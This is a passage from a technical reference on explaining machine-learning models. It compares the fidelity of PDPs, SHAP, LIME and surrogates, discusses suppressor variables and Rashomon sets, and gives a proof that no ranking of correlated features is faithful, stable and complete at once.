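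The row for the model's average output is a control that uses no explanation method. For each feature, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's outputs over real cases with similar values of that feature, then reweighted the curves. This is conditional averaging, which gives identical curves for all four models in the town. Its fidelity of 0.781 is only 0.02 to 0.04 below the reweighted scores of PDPs, ALE and SHAP, and higher than LIME's. The model's outputs on real cases are therefore enough to obtain most of the fidelity in this test, without any queries that could separate its use of one feature from its use of a correlated one.

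The test also hardly distinguishes marginal from conditional Shapley values. Selbæk and Hammer computed both versions of SHAP for the tree-based models, and the two versions' fidelities differed by less than 0.001. The town's model D shows how this can happen. At (1, 1), its marginal values are 11 and −10 and its conditional values are 0.5 and 0.5, but both pairs add up to the correct output.

### When adding up PDPs is the best one can do

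Selbæk and Hammer also prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PDPs is the best additive approximation to the model, meaning that no other sum of one-feature curves has a smaller average squared error. With independent features, marginal and conditional averages are the same, so each PDP gives the model's average output among cases with a given value of the feature. Subtracting the sum of these curves from the model leaves only interactions. These average to zero at every value of each feature, so no one-feature curve can capture any part of them.

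So reweighting the PDPs can't help when features are independent, apart from chance variation in the sample. In simulations with independent features, reweighting changed fidelity by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model, and slightly lowered it for random forests. With correlations of 0.85 between the features, it raised fidelity by 4% for random forests and by 59% for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but didn't test, that neural networks gain more because their outputs away from the data distort their PDPs more than a forest's do.

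A fifth model for the town, f = x1·x2, shows how the theorem fails when features are related. Both of its PDPs are flat, as with the broker's model, so the predictor built from them always returns the average output, 2/3, and has a fidelity of 0. If stated income and the tax record were independent, no additive predictor could do better. But in the town they are equal, so f equals x1² for every applicant, and a single curve in x1 reproduces it perfectly.

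SHAP produces such curves. With the marginal rule, each feature gets 1/6 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1/3 at (0, 0). Adding these values to the average output gives 1, 1 and 0, so the SHAP predictor has a fidelity of 1. At the off-data input (1, −1), it also predicts 1, but the model's output is −1. The SHAP predictor matches the model better than the PDPs do on the town's applicants because it relies on the relation between the features, and it goes wrong where that relation doesn't hold.

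The experiments fit this account. SHAP had lower fidelity than PDPs in all five simulations with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It had higher fidelity on 12 of the 13 real datasets, whose features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one further dataset because the sum of the PDPs for one support vector machine was so far from the model's outputs that it dominated the averages. The figure of 0.702 for PDPs therefore somewhat overstates their fidelity.

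### A near-tie with a model that never saw the black box

On the real outcomes, the SHAP predictor, which adds up SHAP curves, has an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the 0.900 of an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. The black boxes reach 0.917, probably because they also use interactions. The gap isn't large, and even a plain linear model reached 0.883.

The near-tie doesn't show that the two sets of curves are alike, because AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks the cases, and models A to D rank the town's applicants identically. A high AUC also isn't evidence that SHAP describes the black box, since a model that had no contact with the black box scored slightly higher. That evidence has to come from fidelity, and we would also need to know how closely the additive model reproduces the black boxes' outputs. If its fidelity were close to SHAP's, the SHAP curves might contain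 little beyond what any good additive model learns from the same data.

Someone who only wants to know how the features relate to the outcome might reasonably skip the black box and read the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer prefer to keep the black box for its accuracy and explain it with SHAP. They describe the loss of information as small but accept that other considerations matter, such as whether people can contest a decision.

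### Matching outputs with different features

Carmichael and Scheirer tested whether an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs also attributes them to the right features. They used models that are sums of separate terms, so they knew how much each term contributed to each output. For seven combinations of dataset and model, they ranked the explanation methods by how well they predicted the model's output and by how accurately they attributed it to the terms. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.2 to 1. These correlations are rough because each ranking contained only four or five methods.

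In one case, a neural network predicted house prices in Boston partly from a feature based on the proportion of Black residents. LIME captured only the average size of this feature's contribution. MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, missed the effect, so an auditor who relied on it would not have known that the network used the feature.

SHAP came very close to the true contributions, but the test almost guarantees this because Carmichael and Scheirer define a feature's true contribution as its own term in the sum. In an additive model, the marginal Shapley value is that term minus its average. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features did worse, as expected under this definition.

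Mairhöfer and colleagues made a similar comparison for random forests. They measured how closely each surrogate matched the forest's predictions and whether it used the same features as the forest's trees. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was switched on, and 18 other features were irrelevant. RuleFit, which fits a weighted set of if-then rules, matched the forest's predictions best but used features quite differently from the forest. On the real datasets, the most typical tree in the forest best matched the forest's use of features, but for numerical outcomes its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. They conclude that agreement in predictions is not enough to explain a forest. Their measure of feature use requires access to the forest's trees, so an analyst who can only query a model can't apply it.

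### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Rudin (2018) objects to the whole practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the black box either.

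This argument applies to surrogates meant to replace the model, but not to every explanation, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. The slope of 11 in model D's PDP for stated income is exactly right, although nobody could reconstruct the whole model from it. Even with a surrogate, an analyst who can query the model can check whether the two agree about a particular applicant.

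Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate may match nearly all of the original model's predictions and still use completely different features, so comparing predictions may not reveal the difference. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. If a linear model can't fit the true effect of age, some of that effect may appear in its coefficient for race.

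Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. For important decisions, Rudin would replace the black box with a model that people can read. One example is a set of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A readable model needs no surrogate, though people could still mistake its rules for facts about what causes crime.

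Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists deliberately use *idealisations*, false assumptions that simplify a theory or model. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law still helps people understand why a heated gas expands. On this view, a surrogate's differences from the black box don't by themselves make it a bad explanation, and we need to separate useful idealisations from deceptive ones.

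*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* also defends very simple global surrogates as a way for non-experts to understand a complicated model. It notes that simple models in science represent something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model. So we can't test a surrogate of a loan model by checking its predictions against actual defaults, the way we can test the gas law by measuring a gas.

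The comparison with science is a good reply to the complaint that a surrogate is sometimes inaccurate. Engineers can rely on the gas law because they know it becomes inaccurate at high pressures, and an analyst can give similar guidance by reporting a surrogate's fidelity over a stated range of inputs. The comparison is a weaker reply to the complaint about features. The surrogate x1 has perfect fidelity to model B on every applicant in the town, but if the bank used x1 to advise rejected applicants, the bank would tell them to raise their stated income, which model B ignores. No fidelity score computed from the town's records would reveal this problem.

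## From the model to the world: when an explanation supports a conclusion about the data

The bank used the surrogate x1 to advise rejected applicants, and its advice was wrong because its model used the other feature. A sociologist who wants to know how stated income and repayment are associated in the town doesn't have this problem. All four models predict the outcome perfectly, and some questions about the town have the same answer whichever model she queries.

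Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish an audit from scientific inference by attitude. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against a law, an ethical standard or a set of known answers, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn something new from it. The scientist needs a property of the model that corresponds to something in the world, whereas the auditor may care about a single weight or the outputs for impossible applicants, which don't. A scientist has little reason to trust a model that nobody has audited, and Freiesleben and colleagues want several rounds of auditing and improvement before scientific inference begins.

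### What a well-trained model approximates

The loss function determines which property of the data-generating process a model is trained to approximate. If we predict one number for all applicants with features x, their average outcome, E[Y | X = x], gives the smallest average squared error. An algorithm that minimises squared error therefore pushes the model function towards E[Y | X]. Minimising absolute error pushes it towards the median outcome, minimising log loss towards the probability of each class, and minimising the number of mistakes towards the most probable class.

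The loss therefore limits what we can learn from the model. Suppose every applicant's risk of default is below 50%. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible will predict repayment for everyone, so we can't recover the default rate from any summary of its outputs. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest first asking whether we could answer the question using the *optimal predictor*, the best possible model for a given loss. If we couldn't, we can't answer it using a trained model either.

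One question it can answer is how high the average outcome is among people with a given value of feature j. Let m(X) = E[Y | X] be the optimal predictor for squared error. Then

E[Y | X_j = x] = E[ E[Y | X] | X_j = x ] = E[ m(X) | X_j = x ].

The first step uses the *tower rule*: averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. Suppose three quarters of the applicants with debts of 10,000 euros have a job, and that 4% of those with a job and 12% of those without one default. The overall default rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%, the same as if we had counted the defaults in the whole group.

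The last expression is the conditional average from earlier sections, with the optimal predictor in place of the trained model. Plotting it for every x gives a *conditional partial dependence plot*, which Apley calls an M-plot. In the town, its slope is 1 for both features under every model. This is a defect for an auditor, who can't use the curve to distinguish model A from model B. The curve still gives the sociologist the right answer, because people with a stated income of x1 have an average outcome of x1.

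The ordinary PDP doesn't have this advantage. Freiesleben and colleagues require that a small change in the model produce only a small change in the summary, so that the summary of a near-optimal model is close to the truth. They measure the distance between two models by comparing their outputs over the inputs that actually occur. By this measure the distance between models A and D is zero, and their conditional curves coincide, but their PDPs for stated income have slopes of 1 and 11. So when features are related, a model can be arbitrarily close to optimal and still have a PDP that is wrong about the world.

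Other methods can be used to answer other questions about the data-generating process if they also preserve the relations between features. Conditional permutation importance estimates how much worse the predictions would be without a feature, and conditional Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features. An ICE curve shows how the expected outcome differs between people who have the same values for all features but one, as long as such people exist, which they don't in the town.

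### What has to be true first

For an explanation to support a conclusion about the data, the model has to be close to the optimal predictor on real inputs, which is hard to check. A large error doesn't show that the model is bad, since the features may contain little information about the outcome. The analyst can compare the model with other models, but not with the unknown optimum.

She also has to average over the other features as they actually occur together with x. If she has few data, she has to estimate the distribution of those features, which Freiesleben and colleagues warn can be harder than the original prediction problem.

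The question also has to be about association. A model trained on school records may show that pupils with better grades in Portuguese tend to have better grades in mathematics. Whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their mathematics is a causal question, and answering it requires assumptions like those needed to read PDPs causally. Freiesleben and colleagues disagree with Watson here. They accept that conditional sampling is faithful to the world, but say that without further assumptions it reveals only associations.

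Even when all this holds, the model may be unnecessary. An analyst who has everyone's outcomes can group people by their value of the feature and average the outcomes in each group. A model helps when inputs are plentiful but outcomes are expensive to measure or have not happened yet. For instance, a bank may have 100,000 applications on file but only 3,000 loans that have run their full term, and it can use a model to estimate the expected outcomes for the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues advise the analyst to compute the quantity without a model if that is more reliable.

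### An example with school grades

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the method with the Portuguese pupils from the start of this reference. There are 395 records with mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20. An imagined researcher wants to know how the expected mathematics grade relates to the grade in Portuguese. She has trained a neural network on all the features, using squared-error loss.

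1. She combines her training and test data.
2. She adds six copies of the data in which every Portuguese grade is 1, 2 or 3 points higher or lower, because she thinks that pupils' performance varies from day to day and that teachers grade inconsistently.
3. For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's outputs over all rows with that grade.

In the resulting curve, the mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. Her earlier linear model had a constant slope of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91), so it could not have shown that the relation weakens at the ends.

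Very few pupils scored below 8, and the confidence bands around the curve are wide there and above 17. The relation may continue at both ends even if the network has not learned it. The shifted copies provide more rows to average, but they also blur the curve. The average at a grade of 8 includes pupils whose real grades were anywhere from 5 to 11, with their other features unchanged. Averaging over these copies is a compromise between conditional and marginal averaging, and it is reasonable only if the grades are that noisy.

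### How far off the curve may be

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two errors in such a curve. *Model error* arises because the analyst has a trained model instead of the optimal one, and *estimation error* because she averages over a finite number of rows. Heiß and colleagues carried out a finer analysis for ordinary PDPs. They compare the estimated curve with the PDP of the true function E[Y | X = x], and show that

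average squared error = bias² + variance between refits + sampling variance,

where the average is over training sets and over the rows used to draw the curve. The bias has two parts:

- *Model bias* is the error that remains after averaging the curves of models trained on many different data sets. It comes from the learning algorithm.
- *Estimation bias* can arise when the analyst averages over the rows on which she trained the model.

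The variance between refits reflects how much the curve changes when the same algorithm is trained on new data. The sampling variance comes from the choice of background rows for a fixed model.

One of their simulations used two features with a correlation of 0.9 and the formula x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, plus noise. They trained well-tuned boosted trees on 1,000 rows and drew the PDP for x1 from 250 other rows. Its mean squared error was 0.30, of which model bias accounted for 0.29. With eight times as much data, the error was still 0.18. An additive model with extra terms for pairs of features, which could represent the formula, had an error of only 0.009 with the smaller data set. ALE curves from the same boosted trees had an error of 0.047 compared with the true ALE curve. The PDP probably did worse because it depends much more than the ALE curve on how the trees extrapolate.

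Heiß and colleagues could calculate the true PDP because they had written the formula themselves. The town has no true PDP because nobody there has a stated income of 1 and a tax record of 0, so there is no average outcome for such people that the model could approximate.

### Training rows, held-out rows and confidence bands

For PDPs, the estimation bias from reusing the training rows was negligible in these simulations, so the choice of rows mainly affects the variance. Heiß and colleagues compared three ways to use 1,250 rows: training on all of them and averaging over the same rows, training on 1,000 and averaging over the other 250, and five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation involves training five models, each on four fifths of the rows, drawing a curve for each from the remaining fifth, and averaging the five curves. The table shows the variances for one feature of a standard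 test formula, using boosted trees that they deliberately set to overfit.

| Rows used to draw the PDP | Total variance of the curve | Part due to the choice of rows |
|---|---|---|
| The training rows | 0.086 | 0.003 |
| Held-out rows | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.003 |

Most of the variance comes from refitting the model, and cross-validation reduces this variance by averaging five models. The number of rows matters more for ALE curves, because each interval uses only a fraction of the rows. For the ALE curve of the same feature, the total variance was about 1.0 with training rows and 4.7 with held-out rows.

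Using training rows is a problem for permutation importance, however, because it depends on the recorded outcomes. An overfitted model's predictions are too close to the outcomes it was trained on.

An analyst can estimate the variance by refitting the model. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, describe a method that trains k models on resampled versions of the data, draws a curve for each, and puts a band around the average curve:

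average curve ± t × √[ (1/k + n_test/n_train) × variance of the k curves ].

Here t is a constant that depends on k and the confidence level, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of rows in each test set and training set. If every refit used fresh data, 1/k alone would be correct. Resampled data sets share many rows, so their curves are more alike than curves from fresh data would be, and the extra term compensates for this. With 15 refits and test sets a quarter the size of the training sets, the extra term makes the band about 2.2 times as wide. The correction is strictly valid only under strong assumptions, but in Golchian and Wright's simulations, bands without it covered the right values much too rarely.

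Missing data add further uncertainty. Golchian and Wright deleted up to 40% of the values in their simulated data and compared ways of filling the gaps. Filling each gap once made the variance look too small, because the analysis treated the guesses as real measurements. Filling the gaps several times and pooling the results mostly brought the coverage of the confidence intervals close to the intended 95%. In data on 1,599 red wines, replacing missing values with the column average raised the model's squared error only from 0.41 to 0.48, but made alcohol, the most important feature, look far less important than it did in the complete data.

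These bands don't account for model bias. They show where a learning algorithm's average curve probably lies. That curve matches the truth only if the algorithm is unbiased, and Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption. In the simulation with the correlated features, the PDPs of the boosted trees had a standard deviation of about 0.11 between refits, but were typically off by 0.54. In the town, an algorithm that always uses the first column would return model A after every refit, so the band would have no width. An algorithm that always uses the second column would also give a band with no width, but around the opposite result.

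### Features that help without being related to the outcome

Most people who look at an explanation draw a simpler conclusion than a curve with a confidence band. They see that a feature is important and infer that it has something to do with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that many popular methods don't justify even this. They say that a method has the *statistical association property* if

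feature j gets a nonzero importance ⇒ X_j and Y are statistically associated,

apart from chance variation. In their view, a method needs this property if people want to use it to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world.

The problem is *suppressor variables*, which are unrelated to the outcome on their own but improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. The simplest example in the paper has X1 = Y − X2, where X2 and Y are independent. Suppose Y is the weight of a parcel, X1 is the reading of a faulty scale, and X2 is how much the scale reads too low that day, which the clerk knows from a test weight. Parcels weigh 3 or 5 kg, the scale reads too low by 0 or 2 kg, and all four combinations are equally likely.

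| Parcel's weight Y | Scale's error X2 | Reading X1 | Best model: X1 + X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The best model predicts a parcel's weight by adding the scale's error to its reading, and it is always right. Both features have a coefficient of 1, although the error alone is useless for predicting the weight, because the parcels average 4 kg whether the error is 0 or 2 kg.

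Haufe and colleagues point out that changing X2 in the real world wouldn't change the model's output. If someone bends the spring so that the scale reads another kilogram too low, X2 rises by one, the reading falls by one, and the sum stays the same. They therefore question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. If an analyst changes only the number entered for the error, the output does change by exactly that amount, but this is a fact about the program's inputs, not about the scale.

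Their other example is noisier. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X1 is Y plus noise, and X2 is pure noise. The two noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Given X2, the best guess for the noise in X1 is

0.8 × √0.8/√0.5 × X2 ≈ 1.01 × X2,

so the best linear model subtracts this from X1. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are 0.70 for X1 and −0.71 for X2. The feature that is unrelated to the outcome has the slightly larger weight, and it earns it. A classifier that uses only X1 is wrong about 13% of the time, while one that uses both is wrong about 3% of the time.

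Suppressors also occur in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then subtracts the normal blood pressure for the patient's age, and a doctor who sees that age is important may wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often. Using a readable model doesn't solve the problem, because people can misunderstand even a formula as simple as X1 + X2.

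### Which methods credit a suppressor

The table shows the results of applying the methods from earlier sections to the parcel model. The Shapley values are for a 5 kg parcel on a day when the scale reads 2 kg too low.

| Method | Reading X1 | Scale's error X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of PDP, ALE curve or LIME | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Restricted permutation importance | 2 | 1 |
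| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope of conditional PDP | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the conditional PDP assigns no effect to the scale's error. The marginal Shapley values attribute the parcel's extra 1 kg above the average weight entirely to that error, because the scale's reading happens to be average.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the noisy example and finds the same pattern. PDPs, permutation importance, LIME and both kinds of Shapley values all credit X2. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would reverse the decision. With the variances above, the permutation importance of X2 is 0.51, against 1.91 for X1. But the conditional PDP for X2 is exactly flat.

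This follows from the tower rule, which implies that an optimal model's average output at a given value of X2 is the average outcome at that value. If X2 and Y are independent, this average is the same at every value of X2, so the curve is flat. The argument fails for a poor model. If the parcel model added only half the scale's error, its conditional PDP for the error would have a slope of −0.5, because the model would underestimate parcels' weights on days with a large error.

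A test with small synthetic images gave similar results with more features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. An image's class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated disturbance affected the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

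The researchers then measured how often each method ranked a pixel related to the class above an unrelated one. LIME and permutation importance did so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Permutation importance even ranked the upper right corner above the lower left one, which was related to the class and free of the disturbance. The best methods came close to 100% when the signal was strong. One of them calculates the covariance between each pixel and the model's output, which amounts to fitting a straight line to the conditional PDP.

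Common tests of explanations can't reveal the problem, because they remove the features rated as important and check whether the predictions get worse. Removing the scale's error does make the predictions worse, so an explanation that rates it as important passes. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that later work has extended these findings to non-linear models.

### Is the credit a mistake?

One can reply that a suppressor is informative once we know the other features. When the scale shows 3 kg, the parcel weighs 3 kg if the error is 0 kg and 5 kg if the error is 2 kg. Nobody could tell these parcels apart without knowing the error, so an explanation that left out the error would mislead readers about both the model and how to predict a parcel's weight.

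*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) treats these as two kinds of association and shows that neither implies the other. The scale's error is associated with the weight once the reading is known, but not on its own. In the town, each feature predicts the outcome perfectly by itself but adds nothing once the other is known. The guide concludes that we can't learn about more than one kind of association from any single importance score. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) bases its minimal requirement for importance on the conditional kind, so by its standard the scale's error should get credit.

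*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example that partly supports both sides. A patient has eaten breakfast before a test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the test shows 130. If the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is over 99%. If the patient ate 100 grams, it is below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. A doctor should therefore take the breakfast into account when interpreting the test.

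In a chart of Shapley values, a large breakfast can appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and someone who didn't know that eating affects a blood glucose test could take this for health advice. Martin and Haufe calculated these values directly from the probabilities of diabetes, without a trained model, so the misunderstanding doesn't depend on a flaw in a model. Eating and diabetes both affect blood glucose, so glucose is a collider, and knowing its value makes the two associated. Martin and Haufe propose calculating each feature's credit as if someone had set the other features by intervention. The breakfast then gets no credit, but the analyst has to know the causal relations between the variables.

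They also concede that looking at features one at a time isn't enough. In the broker's model, where the gain is the price change times the holding, suppose each is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally likely. Neither the holding nor the price change alone helps predict whether the client gained, but the two together determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to assign both features zero importance. Haufe and colleagues list discovering unknown interactions between genes among the things people want from explanations, but a criterion that considers each gene separately would rule out interactions of this kind.

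*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several definitions of an irrelevant feature without choosing one as correct. The table applies these definitions to the scale's error and to the number of open accounts from the bank example, assuming that the number of accounts is related to default only through debt.

| Question | Scale's error | Number of open accounts |
|---|---|---|
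| Is it associated with the outcome on its own? | no | yes |
| Is it associated with the outcome given the other features? | yes | no |
| Are the best possible predictions worse without it? | yes | no |
| Does changing it alone change the model's output? | yes | no |
| Does changing it change the real outcome? | no | only if more accounts lead people to borrow more |

Raskutti and colleagues add that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods are meant to answer the same question. This is a fair objection to the test with the small images, which scored permutation importance by whether each pixel was related to the class on its own. But many people do read permutation importance that way, and the test shows what happens when they do.

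The distinction also matters to auditors. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a link between sex and job performance, or sex may be a suppressor. For example, if an entrance test underrates women who do the job equally well, a model can use sex to correct their scores, and removing sex from the model would bring back the test's bias. The weight alone doesn't show which is happening, so the auditor also needs to know how sex, test scores and performance are related in the data.

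The reply shows that a method can be right to credit a suppressor, but it doesn't show that every method in the parcel table measures a feature's association with the outcome given the other features. Ordinary permutation importance gives the two features of model D values of 161 and 133, although neither adds anything to the other in the town. A high value therefore isn't evidence that a feature is associated with the outcome, either on its own, as the scale's error shows, or given the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for calculating such measures, also warns that they are not equivalent to general measures of statistical dependence. An analyst who wants to know what a feature adds to the others needs restricted permutation or retraining.

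## Equally accurate models: separating the model's part from the data's part

When an explanation rates a feature as important, an analyst can find out where that result comes from by changing one part of the formula F(I(T), 𝒟, x) from the first section and recomputing the explanation. The parts are the training data T, the learning algorithm I, the background data 𝒟 and the input x.

| What the analyst changes | What she keeps | If the explanation changes | If it stays the same |
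|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by using another algorithm or random seed | Training and background data | The data alone don't determine it | The data may determine it, or the algorithms may share a bias |
| The background data | The model | It depends on which inputs the method averages over | It reflects the model function |
| The outcomes, by shuffling them and retraining | The inputs and the algorithm | It depended on how the features relate to the outcomes | It comes from the algorithm or the inputs |

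Comparing the four models in the town is a test of the first kind. Their PDP slopes for X1 and X2 differ, but each model's two slopes add up to 1 because the outcome in the town rises by one when both entries rise by one. How that sum is divided between the two features depends on the model.

If we shuffle the outcomes among a large number of applicants and retrain, the best prediction for everyone is the average outcome, zero, so the two slopes add up to zero. But the new model could still be 11x1 − 11x2, which predicts zero for every real applicant and has two steep PDPs. The shuffled outcomes can't have produced those slopes, so the slopes must come from the algorithm.

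A flexible algorithm can also find chance patterns in shuffled outcomes. Decision trees, for example, can split applicants at thousands of different incomes but in only one way on a yes-or-no feature, so they tend to use income more even when the outcomes are meaningless. The analyst should therefore shuffle many times and compare the real explanation with all the explanations from shuffled outcomes.

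Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared how changing the model and changing the background data affect SHAP rankings. They used a standard data set of breast tumours with 30 measurements, many of them closely related, and ranked the measurements by their average SHAP values. They called a pair of measurements unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. When they kept one neural network and drew 20 background samples of 50 rows, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable, compared with 4% for samples of 200 rows. When they trained 20 networks from different random starting points, 87% were unstable.

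Researchers who mean to vary only the model can easily change its training data too. In the main experiment with boosted trees, each new random seed also changed the split between training and test cases, and 37% of the pairs were unstable. With the split fixed, 23% were unstable.

### When agreement is weak evidence

An explanation that many models share is more likely to reflect the data if the models err independently. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) explains why scientists trust results that they can reach in several ways. If three independent methods each go wrong one time in five, all three go wrong together less than one time in a hundred. But if the methods go wrong for the same reason, their agreement is no more reliable than a single result. Hancox-Li leaves open whether equally accurate models count as independent.

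Equally accurate models often share a bias, so their agreement may not reflect the data. In the town, every linear method with a small penalty on large weights returns model C, and an analyst who tried five of them might conclude that stated income and the tax record matter equally for repayment. That result comes from the penalty, since model A fits the town's records just as well. Different kinds of model can also share a bias, as in Hooker and Mentch's simulations, where random forests and neural networks both overrated the correlated features.

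In an extreme case, Caraker and colleagues switched off the random sampling of rows and features in their boosted trees, and all 50 runs on the same data produced the same ranking. Because the algorithm was then deterministic, the 50 runs were no better evidence than one. When they kept the seed and changed which 80% of the rows they trained on, 45 pairs became unstable.

Models trained on the same records can also learn the same chance patterns, such as a few defaults that happened to occur among the bank's small number of borrowers over seventy. Only new records would show that such a pattern was due to chance.

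### The range over all good models

An analyst can search for accurate models that differ as much as possible, instead of trying a few algorithms and hoping that they differ. The idea comes from Leo Breiman's observation that many models with very different structures can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Hancox-Li cites an example from Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, who studied models that predict new arrests. Among models of almost equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history.

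Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this observation into a measure. They define a model's reliance on X1 as a ratio:

MR(f) = (average loss with X1 shuffled) / (average loss with the data as they are).

This is permutation importance written as a ratio instead of a difference. A value of 1 means that shuffling X1 does no harm, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The analyst then chooses a class of models, such as all linear ones, and a reference model. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε higher than the reference model's. *Model class reliance* is the range of MR over that set:

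[smallest MR(f), largest MR(f)].

If the largest value is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the smallest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature.

In the town every model has a loss of zero, so the ratio is undefined. Suppose instead that the outcomes vary randomly around their old values with a variance of 1/3. Each of the four models then has a loss of 1/3, and its reliance on X1 is 1 + 4w², where w is the model's weight on stated income. That gives 5 for model A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 485 for D. If the class contains all models with w between 0 and 1, the range is 1 to 5 for both features, so a good model can depend heavily on either feature or not use it at all. If w can take any value, the range has no upper limit, because models like D make such extreme predictions for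 the impossible applicants that shuffling creates.

The method also works for groups of features. If we shuffle stated income and the tax record together, so that each pair stays intact, the reliance is 5 for every value of w. Good models of this form can differ in how they use each feature, but they all rely on the information the two features share.

The range of reliance on a single feature is more informative when the features aren't perfectly correlated. Suppose X1 and X2 each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the outcome is X1 plus noise with a variance of 1. Among linear models whose loss is within 5% of the minimum, reliance on X1 ranges from about 1.5 to 5.1, and reliance on X2 from about 1.0 to 1.4. Every one of these models relies on X1 more than any of them relies on X2, so an analyst has some reason to attribute the difference to the data.

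Fisher and colleagues point out that the range doesn't depend on the algorithm used to pick a model from the class, which removes one source of shared bias. The choice of class is still a source of bias, since a range computed over linear models doesn't cover curved ones. A wider class is harder to search, and in 2018 nobody knew how to compute the range for neural networks.

They also applied the method to COMPAS. They searched a flexible class of models for ones that predicted COMPAS scores fairly well and calculated how much those models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them are probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. That is weaker than assuming that the form of COMPAS's formula is known, but outsiders can't check it.

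### Why no ranking of correlated features has every good property

Many reports give a ranking of features instead of a range. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, a ranking can't have all of three desirable properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
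- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes only the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first more importance and some other model gives the second more. The town's models A and B are such a pair. Suppose a ranking is faithful, complete and stable. Because it is complete, it must place one feature on top, say stated income. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model, including B. But B relies only on the tax record, so a ranking faithful to B must place the tax record on top, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places the tax record on top instead, model A leads to the same contradiction.

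Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof language. They also explain why the assumption often holds. If two features play the same role in the data, swapping them inside a good model gives an equally good model with the two importances exchanged.

The gap between the two importances depends on the kind of model. The table gives the importance of the leading feature in a correlated group divided by that of another feature in the group, where ρ is the correlation between the two features.

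| Model type | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Later trees work on what earlier trees left over, so the feature chosen first takes most of the shared signal |
| Lasso | Infinite | It keeps one feature and drops the others |
| Neural network | Depends on the network | Random starting weights favour one feature |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | Each tree chooses independently |

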